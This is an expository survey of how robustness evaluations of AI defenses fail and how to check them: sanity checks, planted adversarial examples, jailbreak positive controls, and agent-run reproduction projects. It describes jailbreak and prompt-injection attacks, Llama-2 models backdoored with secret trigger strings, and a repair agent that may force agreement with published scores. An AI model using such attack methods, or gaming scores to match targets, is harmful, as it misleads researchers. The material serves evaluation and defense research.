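These rates don't estimate how many published defenses have faulty code, because the researchers chose inputs, networks or layers where errors were likely. The rounding results apply least to defenses whose robustness is measured rather than proved. Even a tiny violation makes a certificate false, but if rounding flips the result for one image in 1,000, measured robust accuracy changes by only 0.1 percentage points. Rounding affects measured results much more when it ruins the gradient that an attack follows, as it did in the defense based on error-correcting codes.

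Ordinary bugs like the one in auto_LiRPA are a better guide to errors in defense code. That bug reached two leading verifiers, even though developers compare their verifiers in regular competitions and check them against each other. The code for a new defense usually gets less checking, so it probably has at least as many bugs of this kind, although these studies didn't measure that.

Such bugs are harder to find without a theorem, because a successful attack may only show that the idea behind the defense was weak. Reviewers then have to create a case with a known answer, for example by planting an input on which a working attack must succeed.

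## Tests that reveal a faulty evaluation

Some tests with known answers take almost no work, because certain comparisons between attacks should come out the same way on every classifier. For example, a one-step attack shouldn't beat a many-step attack. If a paper's results break such a rule, the attack is probably faulty, and a reader can tell this without seeing the code. Carlini and colleagues collected these rules in a 2019 paper that includes a checklist for people who build or review defenses.

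### Sanity checks and the reasons for them

A many-step attack can take the same step as a one-step attack and then keep improving the image, so it should succeed at least as often. When it does worse, the later gradients may be misleading or the steps may be too large. The checklist suggests plotting the loss after every step to see where progress stops.

An attack's success rate should never fall as the limit on the size of its changes rises, because a larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does. With no limit, an attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so the attack should always succeed and the model's accuracy should drop to the level of guessing or below. Sabre's published curve failed this check.

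An attack that follows gradients has all the information available to a gradient-free attack, which sees only the model's outputs. If the gradient-free attack succeeds more often, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two attacks image by image, since averages can hide the problem. Suppose each attack fools the model on 50 of 100 images, but 20 of the gradient-free attack's successes are images where the gradient attack failed. The averages match, yet the gradient attack missed 20 images on which the model can be fooled.

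Random noise should be the weakest attack because it uses no information about the model. The checklist recommends trying at least 10,000 random changes per image, which means a million classifications for 100 images. If noise causes the model to misclassify any image on which the real attack fails, the real attack can be improved.

Doubling the number of attack steps shouldn't raise the success rate. This check would have shown that ten steps were too few in the attack on the ensemble diversity defense. If a defense is randomized, the attack should succeed once the researchers fix the randomness. Researchers should also attack a copy of the model without its defensive parts. If that copy looks robust too, the attack is broken.

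Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known in 2019, doesn't satisfy every item, so an unmet item doesn't always indicate a fault. The checks can also miss a fault. Randomised models defeated most gradient-free attacks at the time, so gradient-based and gradient-free attacks could both do badly on such a model without the results looking suspicious.

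*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that passed such checks even though its gradients were masked. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs of masked gradients, which largely match the checks above, and other researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defense's gradients were sound. Parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network, showed none of the five signs. With perturbations limited to 4/255, an adversarially trained network without the noise kept 51% accuracy under PGD, and one version with the noise kept 61%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 45%, below that of the network without noise. All 16 noisy networks tested showed the same reversal.

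The counterexample is weakened because Popovic and colleagues took the clean result on the five signs from the defense's own paper but broke networks they had trained themselves. It also doesn't count against the full 2019 checklist, which includes averaging over a defense's randomness. It does show that passing a few checks isn't proof. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that such checks mostly give a yes or no, without showing how badly a model masks its gradients, and proposes numerical measures instead.

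### Planting an adversarial example

Sanity checks wait for a symptom to appear. The binarization test, which Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, forces one by altering the defended classifier so that an adversarial example must exist. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Draw 999 random variants of the image, each with changes slightly smaller than the limit ε. Draw one more at the limit itself, with every pixel moved up or down by the full ε.
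2. Run all of them through the defended network as far as its last layer, and keep the numbers that this layer would receive.
3. Train a new last layer with only two answers, "inside" for the original image and the 999 variants and "edge" for the one at the limit. If the layer can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Shift the dividing line very close to the edge image, so that few other images get the answer "edge".
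5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image.

The edge image is within the limit and gets a different answer from the original, so it is an adversarial example by construction. The rest of the network is unchanged, so it should still block the attack's gradient if it did before. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds the edge image or another adversarial example. A sound attack should score close to 1, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

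A low score means that the attack misses adversarial examples that certainly exist, so its failure against the real defense is weak evidence that the defense works. The defense may still be good. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding an error in a proof, which leaves the theorem unproved but doesn't refute it.

The test's difficulty also needs checking, because if the region labelled "edge" is large, even a useless attack will reach it by chance. The team therefore also tried 400 random changes per image. If these do at least as well as the attack, even a high score doesn't show that the attack works.

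Some defenses include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. The team ran the test twice for these defenses. The planted example had to escape the detector in one version and trigger it in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

### Eleven of thirteen evaluations failed

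Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, six of which were among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Eleven evaluations scored below 0.95. Two of those eleven defenses had not been broken before, so their low scores come closest to a real prediction.

One example is a 2021 defense by Sarkar and colleagues, which trains a classifier with guidance from a teacher network. The attack in its evaluation scored 0.04, missing the planted example on 96% of images. After seeing this result, the team checked the code and found that the evaluation handled batch normalization incorrectly. This common type of layer rescales values by their mean and spread. During training it calculates those statistics from the current batch of images, but afterwards it should use fixed values saved from training. The evaluation code had left the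 statistics unfrozen, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack.

Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.0, and robust accuracy on the real defense fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%. The paper gives no figure for either change alone, so the extra steps could account for some of the drop. Still, the test revealed a real bug without anyone first suspecting where it was.

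The other was ML-LOO, a detector whose original attack targeted only the classifier. That attack scored 0.26 on one version of the test and 0.63 on the other. A new attack that also tried to avoid detection scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. The original attack scored low because it ignored half of the defense, and no bug was involved. Since a low score can come from either a code defect or a badly designed attack, someone still has to find the cause.

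The binarization test missed two flawed evaluations. One was EMPIR's, where the attack program worked correctly, but the evaluation set it to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label. If the model had already misclassified an image, the attack could correct the mistake and raise the measured accuracy. The test can't detect this error because its two-answer classifier gets every original image right, so the predicted and true labels are always the same.

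This finding also makes EMPIR the second clear case of a code defect among the thirteen defenses in Tramèr and colleagues' study, unless its developers chose the predicted label on purpose. That raises the clear cases from 8% to 15% (2 of 13), and the clear and possible cases together from 31% to 38% (5 of 13).

In the other missed case, the test was too easy. Random changes produced an adversarial example for more than 75% of images, even after the team increased the number of inside variants to 9,999.

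False alarms are harder to measure because all thirteen defenses were weak, so the study contains no sound evaluation of a strong one. The nearest substitute is the set of improved attacks that broke the defenses. Nine of these thirteen attacks passed the test, and the other four failed even though they had lowered robust accuracy substantially. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that even better attacks probably exist for the defenses those four targeted, but they also acknowledge that a strong attack can fail the test if the planted example is too hard to find.

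They advise developers to start with the hardest version of the test and make it easier until the attack scores nearly 1, then check that random changes score much lower. Developers can therefore adjust the test to some extent until their attack passes, though the check against random changes limits this. Harder versions can also separate good attacks from bad ones. Three attacks on one defense left it with 32%, 8% and 0.7% robust accuracy, and as the team made the test harder, the scores of the two weaker attacks fell while the strongest stayed at 1.0.

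The experiments took about 2,500 hours on single graphics processors, an average of eight days per defense. That includes building better attacks, so running the test alone should take less time. The test is designed for models with an ordinary last layer, and adapting it to defenses that classify in another way takes extra work.

### Six indicators of a failing attack

Pintor and colleagues' method takes less compute because it mostly involves monitoring the attack as it runs. They defined six indicators, each paired with a fix.

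| Indicator | What sets it off | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or calculating it causes an error | Use BPDA for the step that blocks the gradient |
| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 very close points differs from the original by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Silent success | The attack fooled the model at some step but returned an image that doesn't | Return the best image found |
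| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Attack the whole defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the changes | Change the loss function |

The team rebuilt the evaluations of seven defenses, with 100 test images each, and repaired whatever the indicators flagged.

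| Defense | Indicators set off by the original attack | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% → 1% |
| k-Winners Take All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 67% → 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization | 32% → 0% |
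| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 48% → 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 77% → 1% |
| JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid layer | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% → 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 75% → 3% |

An undefended network and an adversarially trained one, with robust accuracies of 0% and 48%, triggered no indicators, as expected when the attack works properly.

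These results are less impressive than they look because Pintor and colleagues picked most of the defenses knowing that those defenses had been wrongly evaluated. Only deep neural rejection was new, and its developers included several members of the same team. The team also chose the 10% and 1% thresholds by looking at the same models. The exact threshold for unstable predictions hardly matters, because the average variation was at least 41% for the two defenses with noisy gradients and at most 3% for the other models.

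The test may have raised false alarms on six further models, which Pintor and colleagues attacked with two of the four attacks in AutoAttack. On every model, the unconstrained attack failed on at least 2 of the 10 images checked. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, but they didn't repair them to see whether robust accuracy would fall. An unconstrained attack can get stuck far from the original image even if an attack limited to 8/255 would not get stuck. Such a failure is a good reason to try another loss function, but weak evidence that the published scores are wrong.

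The indicators can also miss faults, and Pintor and colleagues caution that a stronger attack may exist even when none of the six is triggered. EMPIR's wrong label would probably trigger none of them, because an attack can run normally with the wrong goal. The indicators also detect only attacks that are too weak, so they wouldn't catch one that exceeds its limit, as the first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* did.

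The tests take little extra work. Three of the indicators need only about ten images, and the others use results that the attack already produces. Repairing a faulty evaluation takes more work, because a person has to figure out how to attack the whole defense or find a better loss function.

### Known answers for jailbreak tests

These checks don't transfer easily to language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that even unlimited attacks could not then break some models without considerable manual effort. Automated attacks have improved since, as Nasr and colleagues' results show, but still no prompt is guaranteed to work on every model the way a grey square works on every image classifier. Researchers therefore need a positive control, a test case where a working attack has to succeed.

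The simplest control is to run the same attack on the same model without the defense. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) included this control in its tests of seven safeguards. An attack with fluent prompts succeeded in 74% of attempts on the undefended model and 3% on a model with a separate guard model screening the text. The 74% rate shows that the attack can work and that the harness and judge can register a success, so the 3% rate is evidence that the guard model blocks the attack. Plain harmful requests succeeded only 7% of the time even without a defense, so a low rate on those would be little evidence that a defense works. Nasr and colleagues' fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini would fail this control.

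The same study found that its judge, a language model, sometimes refused to grade a response, most often when the attack had worked. Counting those refusals as safe responses would have lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defense. An undefended control wouldn't reveal this error, because an ASR of 66% instead of 74% would still look like a working attack.

Testing an undefended model also can't expose faults in code that runs only when the defense is on. *0%, 45%, or 99%* gives an example. With the same attack, prompts, defense and judge, the defense's benefit is statistically significant in either three of four settings or none, depending on which text the harness passes to the defense.

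Testing an attack on a deliberately weakened copy of a model is closer to the binarization test. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five Llama-2 models trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt ended with a secret string. Twelve teams searched for strings that would make the answers as harmful as possible. The combined safety score was 12.0 without a string and −37.7 with the planted strings. The best team reached −33.4. Two teams finished within a point of 12.0, so their methods had found almost nothing even though every model had a working string.

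The competition was meant to find backdoors, and it is probably too hard as a test of jailbreak attacks. A method could miss a secret string and still be good at ordinary jailbreaks. The two best teams also compared the five models with each other, which isn't possible with a single defended model. The planted string is more useful for testing a harness, because the researchers already know it. They can add it to every attack and expect nearly every one to succeed. In the harness that Shaw audited, 39 of 43 attacks never reached the agent, so this control could have succeeded at most 4 times (9%). The control could also reveal faulty tokenization of the kind that *AdversariaLLM* corrected, if it garbled the string.

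Planted behaviours need checking before they are used to test search methods. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviours for this kind of testing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened thirteen of these models against criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Seven passed, so a search method that found nothing in one of the other six might still be working properly.

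Another option is to replace harmful questions with questions that have a known answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse mathematics or biology questions and then jailbroke them. They could then grade the answers with an answer key instead of a judge, and use the original model's accuracy as the baseline for the jailbroken one. Some attacks restored nearly all of the original accuracy, while others got past the refusals but lowered accuracy by up to 92%. For some tests, the team reworded math problems to be about bombs so that a model's existing safety training would make it refuse. To check that rewording hadn't made the problems unanswerable, they also wrote versions about unicorns and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that harmless form.

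Nikolić and colleagues built this setup to measure attacks, but it could also test a harness. If fine-tuning removes the refusals but measured accuracy stays far below the original model's, the harness may be losing or misreading answers. The setup can't test a judge of harmful content because it doesn't use one.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends checking judges against responses that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. In its tests, an attack that translated requests into less common languages had a 100% success rate on the model Vicuna according to a keyword judge. The researchers then read one selected response for each of the 50 requests and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Testing the judge on a few labelled examples of this kind would have exposed the problem before the experiment.

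*Fool's Gold* (2026) applies a positive control to the defended model. The defense is meant to make an open-weight model put a hidden fatal flaw into dangerous instructions if someone removes its refusals. Before measuring the flaws, the researchers required an attack on every version of the model to reduce refusals to 20% or less and produce genuine harmful compliance. If an attack failed, they looked for a stronger one and didn't count the failure in the defense's favor. This works because the defense lets the model answer but spoils the content. The same rule couldn't be used to test a defense meant to preserve refusals, because the attack would succeed only if the defense failed.

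A defense can also look strong because it blocks everything. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) studies language models that help analysts examine program files, where an attacker may hide instructions. Its positive control puts a similar instruction in the analyst's own request, where the system should obey it. If the system ignored that instruction too, its resistance to the hidden ones would be much weaker evidence that the defense works.

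For prompt-based and other input-side defenses, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) offers a short audit closer to the 2019 checklist. Users write down what the defense assumes, check the arithmetic behind any guarantee, and report cases where the defense makes attacks more successful. The audit also calls for at least one attack spread over several turns of conversation, because single-turn results didn't predict multi-turn results on any of the six models tested.

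None of these projects ran one control across a set of published jailbreak evaluations, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for image classifiers. The share of published jailbreak evaluations that would fail such a test is therefore unknown.

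## Attempts to rerun or rebuild published work

Planting a known answer takes separate work for each evaluation, so projects that cover many papers have mostly just run the released code or reimplemented the program, then compared the result with the published one. Olszewski and colleagues did this for papers from security conferences, and newer projects use AI agents for most of the work. Reported failure rates across these projects range from 7% to 78%, largely because teams define failure differently.

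In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff described trying to implement 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. Raff succeeded with 162 (64%). These successes are good evidence for the papers, because a separately written program is unlikely to contain the same bug as the original.

The 93 failures are harder to interpret. A paper may have been wrong or left out an important detail, Raff may have made a mistake, or a bug in the original code may have produced the published result. Nobody can find such a bug without reading that code.

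### From 1,652 papers to 46 working defenses

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break published defenses against adversarial examples, so the team needed defenses that run. They started with 612,495 preprints from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier found about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose a defense. The team dropped papers that didn't link to code, then checked the rest by hand and kept 211 that certainly proposed a defense, had code available and differed enough from each other. After a few hours of effort, they could run the defenses from 46 of these papers (22%).

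The drop from 1,652 to 211 doesn't measure how often researchers share code. The team had set GPT-4o to include doubtful cases, so many of the 1,652 papers probably didn't propose a defense. The team also removed near-duplicates, such as the dozens of variants of adversarial training that an attacker would treat the same way.

The drop from 211 papers to 46 shows only how often the code couldn't be made to run. Most of the 165 failures came from outdated software libraries or from missing instructions for installation or training. In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues say they aren't claiming that these papers are incorrect or contain errors. In many cases they just couldn't build a Python environment with the right package versions.

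The 46 successes don't show that the papers were right either. The team warns that it may have chosen poor settings or simplified some defenses, so an attack that breaks its version of a defense may not break the original.

### Agents that got stuck before the attack

Some of the 46 papers had more than one implementation, so the agents had 51 programs to attack. An agent had to complete four steps for each program. The table shows the number of programs for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in the first version of the study, completed each step.

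| Step | Programs completed, out of 51 |
| --- | --- |
| Run the defended model on an image in a standard format | 31 |
| Make the model differentiable, so that an attack has a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful many-step attack | 11 |

An attack counted as successful if it more than halved the model's accuracy. The agent failed on 40 programs, 29 of them before computing a gradient. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version lacks. A defense could therefore survive the benchmark because its software was old.

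The first version also included 24 defenses from the literature that Google researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises with readable code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real programs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% and 21%. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report in the version published at ICML that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real programs, and that a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. The gap suggests that messy code kept many of the real defenses from being broken, although the two sets contain different defenses and some of the real ones may be stronger.

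These appear to be the newest scores on the benchmark, but they are too old to show what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that developed attacks on language models, which outperformed more than 30 existing methods on jailbreak and prompt-injection benchmarks. Today's agents would probably also get further with the 165 defenses that didn't run, although developing an attack is a different task from getting an old repository to work.

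### Thirty jailbreak attacks rebuilt by agents

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used agents to rebuild attacks rather than defenses. One agent reads the paper and writes a detailed plan, another writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan line by line without running it. If the third agent finds a deviation, the code goes back for changes, up to a fixed number of rounds. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average.

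The team rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with help from the original code and 8 from the paper alone. They ran each attack in one setting from its paper, with the same target model and, where possible, the same judge. For three attacks, GPT-4o replaced human judges. The comparison gives the difference between the rebuilt attack's success rate and the published one, so failure is a matter of degree.

The mean difference of +0.26 percentage points understates the disagreement because positive and negative differences cancel. The mean absolute difference was 5.7 points, and results for individual attacks ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. Six were off by more than 10 points, four too high and two too low.

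The average also combines two groups with different results. Based on the ASRs in the paper, the 22 attacks with released code averaged about 2.0 points above the published figures, while the 8 without it averaged about 4.5 points below.

### Debugging only the disappointing results

When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its published attack success rate (ASR), Fang and colleagues gave it a second repair pass. A different agent looked for the cause, patched the attack and, if necessary, the surrounding test code, and measured the ASR again. The system kept the patched version only if its ASR was at least as high as before. Five of the six attacks that went through this pass improved, and the mean shortfall for all six fell from 16.2 points to 7.6.

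Rebuilt attacks that scored above their published results were not investigated the way low-scoring ones were. The largest excess was for SATA-MLM, which masks the harmful words in a request and has the model fill them in. Its rebuilt version scored 88%, compared with a published 68%. Fang and colleagues attribute the excess to more reliable retries and a steadier focus on the main masked word. Both are changes to the attack, and they might have been removed if high scores had also been investigated.

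Suppose ten rebuilt attacks all contain bugs, and five score 15 points too low while the other five score 15 points too high. The mean difference from the published scores is zero, and the mean absolute difference is 15 points. If the team fixes only the five attacks that score too low, the mean difference rises to +7.5 points and the mean absolute difference falls to 7.5. The rebuilt attacks now seem to agree much better with the papers, although half of them still contain bugs and the average ASR is too high.

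In *Jailbreak Foundry*, the effect on the average was smaller. The pass raised six of 30 attacks by an average of 8.6 points, which adds about 1.7 points to the overall mean. Without the pass, the mean would have been about −1.5 instead of +0.26.

A bigger concern is that the repair agent treats the published figure as a target. If a lenient judge had inflated an attack's published success rate (ASR) from 60% to 80%, a faithful copy tested with a better judge would score 60%. The agent would then look for a nonexistent bug and might close the gap by adding retries. The matching scores would hide the original judge's error. The agent didn't always force agreement, however. For an attack called ISA, it found that the core logic already matched the original code, and the final ASR stayed 16 points below the published one.

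Checking low scores more closely makes sense when the goal is to build strong attacks, because small mistakes in a prompt or a retry loop can ruin an attack. Fang and colleagues conclude that such mistakes caused most of the shortfalls. But this procedure is a poor way to measure how often published results hold up, because it accepts high scores without rechecking them. Developers who check their code only when a new defense looks weak introduce the same bias.

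Besides comparing attack success rates (ASRs), the team checked four of the rebuilt attacks against the original code on eight criteria, such as prompts, control flow and search budget. All four passed. Only one of them, ReNeLLM, was among the six attacks whose rebuilt ASR was off by more than 10 points. Its ASR was 13.5 points too high, and the check found only small differences from the original code, such as a fixed randomness setting that the original varied.

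### How a weak copy flatters a defense

For five attacks with released code, Fang and colleagues also had the agents work from the paper alone. The mean ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The team chose some of these attacks because their rebuilt versions had exceeded the published results by the most, so the 20-point difference probably isn't typical.

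The largest difference was for GTA, an attack that draws the model into a game-theory scenario over several turns. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 100% when the agents rebuilding it had the code and about 51% when they didn't. When they had the code but a different model wrote the plan, the ASR fell to 46%. All three versions were based on the same paper, so the differences came from how well the agents had rebuilt the attack.

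A developer might test a new safeguard with the weaker copy of GTA, measure an ASR of 51%, and compare this with the published 100% for an undefended model. The safeguard would seem to have stopped about half of the attacks, even if it had stopped none. The developer could catch this mistake by running the same copy on the undefended model, where the ASR would also be about 51%.

Even that control doesn't show that the safeguard works against the original attack. A safeguard might cut the weak copy's success rate from 51% to 5% by blocking one clumsy phrase that the original attack doesn't use, and the original might still succeed every time.

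Fang and colleagues rebuilt only attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, so their results can't provide a failure rate for published defenses. They list turning defense papers into working code as future work.

### More than 2,000 papers in 19 days

A much larger project covered papers on every subject at ICML 2026. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, participants could choose any accepted paper between 15 July and 2 August, have a coding agent test its claims, and publish a logbook of the experiments. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructed the agents to attempt a reproduction even if a paper had no released code.

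Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. A paper can fall into more than one category in the table, because one of its claims can hold up while another fails.

| Outcome | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 12% (266 papers) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
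| Conflicting results from independent teams | 11% (242 papers) |

Abid's total of 35,908 claims works out to 16 per paper but about 5 per logbook. The logbooks of the two leading participants also covered about 5 claims each, so the total probably counts a claim once for each participant who tested it.

Many of the remaining claims were inconclusive because the original code or data was missing, or because the agents' tests were too small. So the 49% of papers without a verified claim can't be counted as wrong.

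### One judge and many logbooks

An automated judge read each logbook and gave a verdict on each claim. Hugging Face awarded two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one point for a small-scale ("toy") reproduction, and nothing otherwise. Because full reproductions and falsifications earned equal points, participants had no incentive to agree with the paper. But the ranking added up points across papers, so participants gained most by covering as many papers as possible. The two leaders published 363 and 352 logbooks, or about 19 a day each.

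The rules also allowed participants to replace a paper's main language model with a similar open one and still count the result as a full reproduction, if the model itself wasn't the paper's contribution. That may be reasonable for a paper about training methods, but a change of model matters much more for a jailbreak defense. Fang and colleagues found that one attack, JAIL-CON-CIT, had an ASR of 0% on one model and 100% on another.

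A reader replied to ProCreations, the second-place participant, with a recount of the public verdicts. GLM-5.2 had judged every logbook, and it had marked 405 claims in 240 papers as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Of the 267 claims marked falsified in ProCreations' logbooks, 142 (53%) were marked verified in another participant's logbook.

One of these disagreements concerned a mathematical result that was supposed to hold for a range of values. ProCreations tested the endpoint of the range and found that the result failed there. Another participant tested four values inside the range and attributed a miss near the endpoint to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its conclusion. The reader considered the endpoint test the better experiment and concluded that a verdict applies to the logbook rather than the paper.

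Even a correct falsification may have little to do with a paper's method. *Falsification logbook*, which examines a paper about relational reasoning in language models, reports that a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables and figures showed all six claims to be false. For example, the paper reports a 45% drop in accuracy, but its data show 35%. This check is useful for finding reporting errors, but it can't show whether the experiment was sound because the participant didn't run any model.

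Some tests had little to do with the paper they were meant to check. *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* describes a logbook whose author gave a model ten problems and checked whether a second attempt solved any it had missed at first. The author justified the test by citing what most language-model papers claim, and expected only the lower score for a toy reproduction.

People confirmed some of the errors. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, experiments too short to reveal counterexamples, a loss function that differed between theory and code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens. The mismatched loss function is a clear code defect, and the padding problem probably is too. The flawed theorem and the short experiments would have been problems even with perfect code. Further review overturned some of the agents' claimed falsifications.

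The published shares don't separate safety or robustness papers from the rest. Someone could count them separately, because the verdicts are public and each logbook is tagged with its paper. But the judge's weaknesses would affect that count too, and people would still have to check which falsifications were caused by code.

Human reviewers are slower but give each study more attention. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for this year's edition, an official NeurIPS track.

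### Reading the code of a random sample

An agent can also compare a paper with its code without repeating the whole experiment. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues did this for 100 randomly chosen empirical papers. Random selection avoids the main weakness of audits like Carlini's, which started from defenses that already looked suspicious.

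The AuditOwl system found code for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of 7 per paper. It rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most involved missing code or differences between what the paper describes and what the code does, but others were technical bugs or serious problems of method. Only 8% of papers had code that the system could find for every result it traced.

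Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% to be incorrect, or 10.0% if trivial findings are included. False alarms therefore seem rare, but this check doesn't measure how many problems the system missed.

Under the definition used for Sabre and the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied, a difference between a paper and its code is a code defect. A large share of papers probably have at least one, but this does not mean that their results are wrong. A program can use a different default setting from the paper and still give nearly the same score. Determining whether a discrepancy matters requires correcting it and measuring again.

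Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used a language model to rerun the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). That total counts a wrong digit in an appendix the same as a wrong conclusion.

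### Code that doesn't run and code that is wrong

Carlini and colleagues couldn't run 78% of the 211 defenses, which matches the economics figure only by coincidence. The two figures measure almost opposite things, because the economics programs produced numbers that someone could compare with the article and these defenses produced none.

| Project | What counts as failure here | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
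| Raff (2019) | A newly written program didn't confirm the paper | 93 of 255 (36%) |
| AutoAdvExBench | The released defense didn't run after a few hours | 165 of 211 (78%) |
| Jailbreak Foundry | The ASR was still more than 10 points too low after repairs | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| ICML 2026 reproductions | The judge marked at least one claim as falsified or contested | 23% of 2,226 |
| AuditOwl | The system couldn't retrieve any code | 13 of 100 (13%) |

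These percentages don't measure how many papers have wrong results because of a code defect. Including broken installations in that share would greatly inflate it. Whether code runs doesn't show whether a defense works, since a library change can break the code for a sound defense. Sabre's evaluation ran but produced impossible numbers, and RepNoise's test code reproduced its published figures exactly even though the attack was training on padding.

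Leaving out the code that doesn't run can also distort the estimate of how many defenses have bugs. Suppose an auditor examines the 46 working defenses and finds that a bug changed the result of 5 (11%). The share for all 211 could be anywhere from about 2%, if none of the other 165 has such a bug, to 81%, if all of them do. The 11% applies to the whole group only if working and non-working code have similar rates of these bugs, and they may not. Researchers who document their installation carefully may also check their attacks more carefully, but many repositories may have stopped working only because they are old.

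Reading the source can narrow this range, since an auditor can spot a wrong line even in a program that won't start. But the auditor can't fix the line and measure the defense again until the program runs. Updating the program for a newer library may also change its behavior, which makes any new score harder to compare with the old one. A count of code defects should therefore list most of the 165 defenses as "unknown".

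## What artifact evaluation checks and what it has achieved

Most of the 165 defenses that Carlini and colleagues couldn't run depended on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. Security conferences try to prevent such problems through artifact evaluation. A committee obtains a paper's code and data, tries to run the code, and awards badges that appear on the paper. The software engineering conference ESEC/FSE introduced the practice in 2011. Two applied security conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, adopted it in 2017. The four leading security conferences followed, starting with USENIX Security in 2020 and ACM CCS in 2023, and then NDSS and IEEE S&P.

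Sabre appeared at S&P in May 2024 and probably never went before an artifact evaluation committee. That August, Olszewski's talk *Well, It Worked on My Computer* (2024) listed the years in which conferences started artifact evaluation, and the entry for S&P was still a question mark.

### From accepted paper to badge

Authors usually submit their artifact within weeks of the paper's acceptance. They choose which badges to apply for and supply instructions, often with an appendix that lists the paper's main claims and explains how to reproduce each one. At least two committee members then test the artifact. Most members are graduate students, postdocs or other researchers. In its *Call for AEC Members* for 2024, USENIX Security asked each member for one review per submission cycle and estimated 10 to 15 hours of work. In its call for 2025, it expected each member to review about two artifacts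 per cycle.

Under ACSAC's 2026 reviewer guide, reviewers spend the first week, called "kick the tires", checking that they can access everything, running a small example, and planning which claims to test. Over about the next four weeks, they run the experiments, inspect the code, and send the authors questions anonymously. The authors may change the artifact in response, including to fix bugs. The reviewers base their decision only on the last version, regardless of how many problems they found earlier.

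Experiments should generally take no more than a day. If the original experiments took longer, the authors can offer a smaller version and explain why it still supports the paper. IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process* has the same limit.

There are three main badges, which USENIX Security's *Badges* defines in much the same way as the other conferences. Available requires only that the artifact is in a permanent public archive, whether or not the code works or is correct. Functional requires the committee to find that the artifact is documented, contains the key components that the paper describes, and runs. Reproduced requires the committee to obtain the paper's main results with the artifact, within an allowed tolerance. ACM CCS's *Call for Artifacts* also offers Reusable, a higher grade of Functional for artifacts that others can easily build on.

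The table gives recent schedules. The USENIX Security dates are for the Functional and Reproduced badges.

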